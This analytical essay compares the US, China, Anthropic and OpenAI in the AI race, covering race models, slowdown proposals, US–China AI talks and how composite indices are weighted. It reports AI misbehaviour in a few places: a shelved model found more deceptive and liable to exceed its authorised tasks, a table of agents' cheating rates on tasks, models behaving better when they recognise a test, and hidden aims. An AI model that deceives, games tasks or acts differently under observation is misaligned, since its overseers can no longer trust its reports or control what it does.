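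Whether China would race anyway is less clear than either side suggests. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear set on beating the US to superintelligence, which fits what Chan told Congress about Beijing's priorities. They warn that American talk of a race could change that. But Alibaba has said publicly that it is aiming for superintelligence, and a government can change course faster than a rival can catch up.

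A weaker version of the case is only that governments should drop safety rules to win. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that this depends on three assumptions: that a faster country gets a lasting lead, that rules slow it down a lot, and that a lead without rules makes it safer. He rejects all three. Against the first, he says the American lead over China fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but percentage gaps in Arena ratings mean little. The lag in months is better evidence that the lead doesn't last. Against the second, he credits environmental rules with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, though subsidies and cheaper batteries also contributed a lot. His third objection is the most convincing. If models spread within months, a dangerous ability that one country releases carelessly will soon be available to its enemies too.

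### How AI companies behaved in 2026

The Armstrong model would predict very little safety work in 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic are almost level, several other firms are close behind, and some of their leaders openly dislike one another.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, doesn't fit that prediction. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

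The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have nothing to sell until the race ends, but OpenAI has customers now, and few businesses want an agent that lies or exceeds its instructions. Firms therefore have a reason to fix the faults customers can see, but much less reason to look for faults that would appear only in a far more powerful system. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Nobody knows whether it would hold back a model for a year if Anthropic were about to pull ahead.

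The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Maker | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The two firms with the most capable models had the lowest rates in this group. That is mildly reassuring, because in the Armstrong model the danger depends on how careful the winner is, not on how careful the average firm is. It also fits the idea that a firm that is behind has more reason to cut corners. But Google had both a fairly good result and the worst one, so a firm's position in the race can't fully explain the rates. OpenAI's low rate so soon after it shelved GPT-6.1 suggests that the extra work may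 have helped.

These rates don't measure the risk of losing control. An agent that cheats on a programming task is usually taking a shortcut, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. But even a low rate adds up. If the same rates held outside tests, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 8 of every 1,000 tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 on about 41, and firms now run far more tasks than people can check.

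### Proposals to slow the race down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the means to slow down, not for everyone to stop. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, such tools would make it easier for each side to trust that the other was pausing.

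Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was among those who backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out what he wanted American law to require:

- Frontier laboratories would have to assess the risks of their models and let outsiders test them.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories.
- The government could block a training run that it considered too dangerous.
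- A laboratory with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. The waiting period is meant for the point when AI begins to speed up its own development, which is the most important step in the argument for a decisive advantage.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established firms would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic leads on capability and revenue and can pay for evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But the waiting period would mostly bind whoever has the strongest model, which is currently often Anthropic. A rule also isn't necessarily bad just because it helps whoever proposed it.

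China is a harder problem. Its best model is only about three months behind, so a single 90-day wait that China didn't match could use up nearly the whole American lead. On the private tests that show a lag of eight months or more, the US could wait twice and still be ahead. In either case, a country that expects to wait several times needs its rival to wait too.

Anyone who expects misaligned superintelligence could instead object that 90 days is far too short. Evaluators can run many tests in that time, but they can't solve a research problem that has been open for decades, and a model that hides its aims may still be hiding them afterward.

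### What the US and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026, the two governments made AI part of their regular trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping then visited Washington. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) that the countries would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

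The U.S. and China agreed to a super intelligence dialogue and an incident channel, but they left out most of the details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

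Expectations for the November talks were more specific. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects: a shared scale for grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a larger say for China and other countries. It argued that the two sides can't coordinate unless they agree on what counts as a major risk. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two countries to share methods of testing AI and set up a direct way to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

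Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI that Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. It addresses one cause of accidental war, though neither side can easily check whether the other complies. "Involved" could also mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button when a computer recommends it.

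In that account, Bessent did not mention an agreed scale of risks or a deadline for reporting incidents. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules. Nothing the two governments have announced would slow either country's progress towards superintelligence.

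Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the arguments over chips and export controls unsettled. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the improved relationship.

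In the Armstrong model, chip restrictions lower the risk by increasing the leader's lead, but they may also raise it by increasing enmity. If the lead grew from 0.1 to 0.2 while enmity rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would stay at 60%. An incident channel might reduce enmity a little, and neither country would have to give up any of its lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

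## Combining the measures into a verdict

An overall verdict on who is ahead in AI depends on how much weight each measure gets. There are several ways to choose the weights, and they don't all put the same country first.

### The leaders so far

| Measure, for nations | Leader | Figures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | US | China about 3 months behind, or 8 on private tests | December 2026; spring 2026 for private tests |
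| Best open-weight model | China | About 3 months ahead of the US | December 2026 |
| Compute, by location | US | 72%, against about 10% for China | October 2026 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Close | 48% for Chinese models | June 2026 |
| Private investment | US | 23 times China's | 2025 |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | US | About 7.5 times China's | 2026 |
| Adoption rate | UAE | 73.3%, against 33.0% for the US | Second quarter of 2026 |
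| Number of users | China, probably | More than 700 million | June 2026 |
| New industrial robots | China | 59% of the world total | 2025 |
| Economic growth, US and China only | China | 5%, against about 2% | 2025 |
| Human Development Index | Iceland | China is 74th | 2026 edition |
| Welfare gained from AI | Unknown | Estimates cover only the US | 2026 |

| Measure, for firms | Leader | Figures | Date |
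|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Anthropic | 65, about 3 points ahead of OpenAI | November 2026 |
| Quarterly revenue | Anthropic | $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Adjusted operating result | Anthropic | Profit of $2.5 billion, against a loss of $10.9 billion | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Valuation | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion, against $1.25 trillion | November 2026 |
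| American business customers | Anthropic, narrowly | 41%, against 39% | May 2026 |
| Individual users | OpenAI, almost certainly | No comparable count | 2026 |
| Fewest runs with cheating | OpenAI | 0.8%, against 4.1% for Anthropic | December 2026 |

Counting the rows each country leads doesn't settle which is ahead, because the result depends on which measures are included. The US and China lead four rows each in the first table, but an analyst could break the tie by adding AI revenue, which favours the US, or patents, which favour China.

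### How Stanford's index works

A composite index combines many measures into one score. One of the best known is Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, which ranks 36 countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, describe a version with 42 indicators in eight groups, or "pillars". They put every indicator on a scale from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest:

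score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 100

They then take a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the pillars.

The formula turns an absolute measure, such as investment, into a relative one, because each country's score depends on the other countries' figures. In 2023 China had $7.8 billion of private AI investment and the US had $67.2 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, China scored about 12 on this indicator. By 2025 Chinese investment had grown by 60%, but American investment had more than quadrupled, so China would score only about 4.

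| Pillar | Weight, from 0 to 10 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 29% |
| Economy | 8 | 23% |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17% |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11% |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 6% |
| Education | 2 | 6% |
| Public opinion | 2 | 6% |
| Diversity | 1 | 3% |

Four senior members of the Stanford team each proposed weights, and the team used the median. The weights partly reflect the quality of the data. For example, the four considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave them low weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the team uses the median of all the countries.

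When the index's weights are multiplied together, academic papers and their citations make up about 12% of the total score, roughly three times as much as the number of notable AI models. The share of businesses that use AI has no weight because the team found no survey that covered enough countries, so the index leaves out the kind of adoption that matters most in Ding's argument. It also has no measure of welfare.

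Users who disagree with the weights can change any of them with a slider. Somebody who set everything except patents to 0 would put China first, because it granted nearly three times as many AI patents as the US in 2023. But the sliders don't go below 0, so a person who thinks AI laws hold a country back can ignore the number of laws it has passed and can't subtract points for them.

### The latest ranking, and a Chinese rival

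*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, November 2025), the latest edition, added data for 2024 and shortened the list of indicators. The US scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59 (Outlook Business, *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*). The next seven countries range from South Korea with 17.24 to Canada with 15.56, and Singapore is sixth with 16.43 (Ullah, Aigazine). Fewer than two points separate those seven, so a small change in the weights could reorder them, but the US would stay first under most weights.

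The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a government body, publishes a similar index that covers 46 countries using 41 indicators. In its July 2026 edition, the US scored 78.44, almost the same as in Stanford's index, but China scored 60.49 (Science and Technology Daily, 2026).

The two indices also differ on whether China is catching up. In the Chinese index, the American lead shrank from 22 points for 2023 to 18 for 2025. In Stanford's, it grew from 30 points for 2023 to 42 for 2024, though some of that growth may come from the change in indicators. Both rank the US first, which is more convincing coming from a Chinese government institute than from an American university.

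### A small index for the US, China and Singapore

An index with only two measures shows how much depends on the weights. The investment figures below come from Stanford HAI. The adoption rates are Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025, as reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The other two rows use rounded counts of people aged 15 to 64.

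| | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Investment per person aged 15–64 | $1,300 | $13 | $414 |
| Adoption rate | 26.3% | 15.4% | 58.6% |
| Number of users | 58 million | 150 million | 2.6 million |

Stanford's formula converts these figures into scores from 0 to 100.

| | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
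| Total investment | 100 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Total users | 37.5 | 100 | 0 |
| **Totals, equal weights** | **68.7** | **51.9** | **0** |
| Investment per head | 100 | 0 | 31.2 |
| Adoption rate | 25.2 | 0 | 100 |
| **Per head, equal weights** | **62.6** | **0** | **65.6** |

With equal weights, the US comes first in totals and Singapore comes first per head. To find the weight at which first place changes hands, call the weight on investment w, so that the weight on use is 1 − w. In totals:

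US = 100w + 37.5(1 − w)

China = 3.7w + 100(1 − w)

The US and China tie when w = 62.5 / (62.5 + 96.3) = 0.39, so the US is first if investment gets more than 39% of the weight, and China is first if it gets less. Per head, the threshold is 52%, with the US first above it and Singapore first below it.

These thresholds are more useful than the rankings because they let readers apply their own priorities. If a reader gives investment 80% of the weight, the US wins whether the comparison uses national totals or per-person averages, but at 45% the winner depends on which of the two the reader chooses.

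The thresholds also show which uncertainties matter. Microsoft's figure for China may be far too low. If we instead use the official Chinese count of 700 million users in June 2026, with Microsoft's rates for the US and Singapore in the same quarter, the threshold in totals rises from 39% to 48%. The US would still win with equal weights, but by only about three points.

A less obvious problem is that removing one country can change the order of the others, because the countries included set the ends of each scale. Suppose investment gets 51% of the weight in the per-head index. Singapore comes first with 64.9, the US second with 63.4, and China last with 0. If the analyst drops China, the US scores 51 because it has the higher investment, and Singapore scores 49 because it has the higher adoption. The US now comes first, although investment and adoption are unchanged in both countries. An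 analyst can avoid this by fixing both ends of each scale in advance, as UNDP does in the Human Development Index.

### Leading on every measure

The safest way to avoid arguments about weights is to call one country ahead of another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. Economists call this dominance, but the term does not imply power over a rival.

In the small index, this rule puts the US ahead of Singapore in totals, since the US has more investment and more users. It also puts the US ahead of China per head. No choice of weights could reverse either result. But the rule does not rank the US against China in totals, or against Singapore per head.

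The more measures an analyst includes, the less often the rule gives an answer. If two countries had an even chance of leading on each of two unrelated measures, one of them would lead on both half the time. With five measures, one would lead on all of them about 6% of the time, and with ten, about 0.2%. Real measures tend to rise together, so clear results are more common than that. Still, neither the US nor China leads the other on everything in the table of nations, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI leads the other on every measure.

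### Minimum standards

A weighted average lets a very good score make up for a very bad one. Suppose country A scores 95 for capability, 95 for growth and 5 for keeping its AI under human control, while country B scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, A wins by 65 to 60. Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root, as in the Human Development Index, would put A well behind, by 36 to 60. But A could still make up for its lack of control if its other scores were high enough.

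A minimum standard rules this out. If a country must score at least 50 for human control, A fails, whatever its other scores. Such standards suit outcomes people could never reverse, such as losing control to a misaligned system, a coup by the people who run the AI, or surveillance that keeps a regime in power for good. Growth can't compensate people for these outcomes, because they would no longer have any say in how their country uses it.

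OpenAI applied a standard of this kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for failing its alignment tests. A country would be harder to judge because there is no accepted measure of human control. An assessor could instead ask whether people can still shut down the most capable systems, whether outsiders can inspect those systems for hidden loyalties, and whether voters can remove the politicians who command them.

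Minimum standards can also separate countries that are nearly equal. If the minimum is 50, a country that scores 49 fails and one that scores 51 passes. For risks, the assessor has to set a maximum acceptable probability, because no country can guarantee zero risk. If every country fails, the verdict is that nobody is winning, which a weighted average can't show because it always ranks some country first.

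### Judging countries by their own goals

An analyst can also judge each country by its own government's goals. For the US, that means Sacks's target of 80% of the world market, and for China, its 70% target for smart devices and AI agents by 2027. This method accounts for the two governments wanting different things. Both could succeed, since China's target doesn't depend on other countries.

Judging countries against their own goals rewards modest goals. A country that aimed for 10% adoption and reached 12% would beat one that aimed for 90% and reached 80%. A government can also escape judgement by keeping its goal vague, as both governments have partly done with these targets. The method is therefore useful for checking whether a government kept its promises, but it is a poor way to rank countries.

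### When "ahead on most measures" runs in a circle

Politicians often say that their country is ahead on most measures. If there are two countries and an odd number of measures, one country is always ahead on most of them unless the two tie on one, but with three countries there may be no such leader.

| Rank | Capability | Adoption | Welfare gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | B | C |
| 2nd | B | C | A |
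| 3rd | C | A | B |

Country A beats country B on capability and welfare, B beats C on capability and adoption, and C beats A on adoption and welfare. Each country is ahead of one rival on most measures and behind the other, so no country is ahead overall. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785 for elections, with voters in place of measures.

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A on most measures, an analyst can determine the overall winner by choosing the order of comparison. Comparing A with B first, and then the winner with C, makes C the overall winner. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B. A claim to be ahead on most measures is therefore worth checking against each rival separately.

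### Common mistakes

People often choose the measure after they know the result. Suppose ten equally good laboratories take 20 tests and luck decides who comes first in each. On average, about 88% of them would win at least one test and could advertise a first place. A common sign of this practice is a very narrow category, such as the front-end coding test that Kimi K3 won in July 2026. Another is a speaker who switches measures between speeches. Choosing the tests in advance, as CAISI did, avoids the problem.

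Inputs such as dollars, chips and patents are easy to mistake for results, but they are useful only for what people do with them. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, from ciw.news, reports that China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, but that American patents receive more than half of the citations from later ones. Microsoft points out that American leadership in infrastructure and innovation has not by itself led to broad adoption. A simple check is to ask whether people would want more of something for its own sake, as they would with recovery from illness but not with data centres.

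Mixing totals with rates can give a tiny country nearly the same score as a huge one. In Stanford's sub-index of economic competitiveness for 2023, China came second with 27.09 and Luxembourg, which has fewer than 700,000 people, came third with 26.25. The sub-index combines totals, such as private investment, with rates, such as the share of LinkedIn members who have AI skills. China gains from the totals and Luxembourg from the rates, so their similar scores don't mean that they are equally competitive in any ordinary sense.

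Old figures often appear in new articles. Ullah's article about Stanford's 2025 ranking gives per-head scores of 46.84 for Luxembourg, 43.72 for Singapore and 27.29 for the US, the same scores Fattorini and colleagues published for 2023. IT之家 gives Singapore's adoption rate for the second quarter of 2026 beside the UAE's rate for the first quarter. Copying errors can do more harm. Stanford HAI puts adoption in the UAE at 54%, but Microsoft's table for late 2025 has 64.0%. The 54% looks like a misprint, but anyone who repeated it would put Singapore first. Readers can catch both problems by checking the original source and the date of the data, which can be two years earlier than the date of the article.

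A good measure can also stop being useful once people pursue it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the money supply tended to break down when governments used them to control the economy. A measure usually works because it rises along with something people care about. Once people are rewarded for raising the measure, they look for the easiest way to do it, which may do nothing for the original aim.

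For example, Chinese local governments subsidized patents for years, until the national patent office told them in 2021 to phase out the payments because they had encouraged low-quality applications. AI targets could create the same problem, since a company can raise its share of tokens by making answers longer, and an official can meet an adoption target by counting new phones.

Goodhart's law applies when a targeted measure rises but related measures that nobody rewards stay the same. Suppose a ministry sets a target for staff to use AI every month, and the share who do rises from 30% to 90%. If the public still waits as long for permits as before, staff may be opening the program mainly to meet the target. An analyst can check for this by always tracking a second measure that carries no reward.

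### Trump's claim that the US leads "by a lot"

President Trump said in August 2026 that the US was leading China "by a lot" in AI (IANS). In July he had told reporters that the US was leading "substantially" and would stay ahead (*US Ahead of China in AI*, 2026). He named the two competitors but didn't say how he was measuring the lead or what the winner would gain.

"By a lot" also needs a definition, and a reasonable one is at least twice the rival's figure, or at least a year ahead for measures of time. By that standard, the US leads by a lot in compute, private investment, capital spending and AI revenue. Its lead in models is much smaller. In June, Sacks put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*), and Raschka's estimate for December is about three months. China installs nine times as many industrial robots as the US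 and probably has several times as many AI users. Nobody knows which country's people gain more from AI.

Trump was right about the resources for building AI, exaggerated the lead in models, and was wrong about industrial robots and probably about the number of users. His "by a lot" is unproven for AI as a whole. Someone who gives little weight to how widely AI is used could still accept it, but someone who requires a country to lead on every measure would reject it. Neither country has shown that it could keep much more capable systems under human control, so if winning requires at least that, the US may be ahead but hasn't won.

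A Chinese model that beat the best American one on private tests chosen in advance would reverse the verdict on models. China would need about seven times its present compute to match the US, even if the US added none. Better data alone could change the verdict on use, because the present figures are so poor. If a survey asked workers in both countries the same questions and found that Americans used AI far more in their jobs, Trump's claim would be much stronger.

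### The claim that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI

In November 2026 Artificial Analysis announced that OpenAI had the second-best model on its Intelligence Index, about three points behind Anthropic's. This ranking alone doesn't establish that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI overall. The gap is small and OpenAI's model did better on scientific research tasks, so the two firms are close to level on capability.

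Anthropic is ahead commercially, but neither it nor OpenAI is clearly ahead in technology. Anthropic has more revenue, even when partner sales are counted the same way for both, and a better operating result, though OpenAI almost certainly has more individual users.

A minimum standard could change the choice between OpenAI and Anthropic. A bank that refused to use any agent that cheated in more than 1% of Gray Swan's test runs could accept GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8%. It would have to reject Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated in 4.1%, despite Anthropic's higher revenue and valuation.

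OpenAI would reverse the commercial verdict if it stopped losing money and overtook Anthropic in revenue, counted the same way. Its adjusted revenue is about $14 billion and Anthropic's is about $17 billion, so it would need about 21% more to catch up if Anthropic's stayed the same. The capability ranking could change within weeks, as it did in November, so anyone who repeats a claim about the best model should check the ranking that day.
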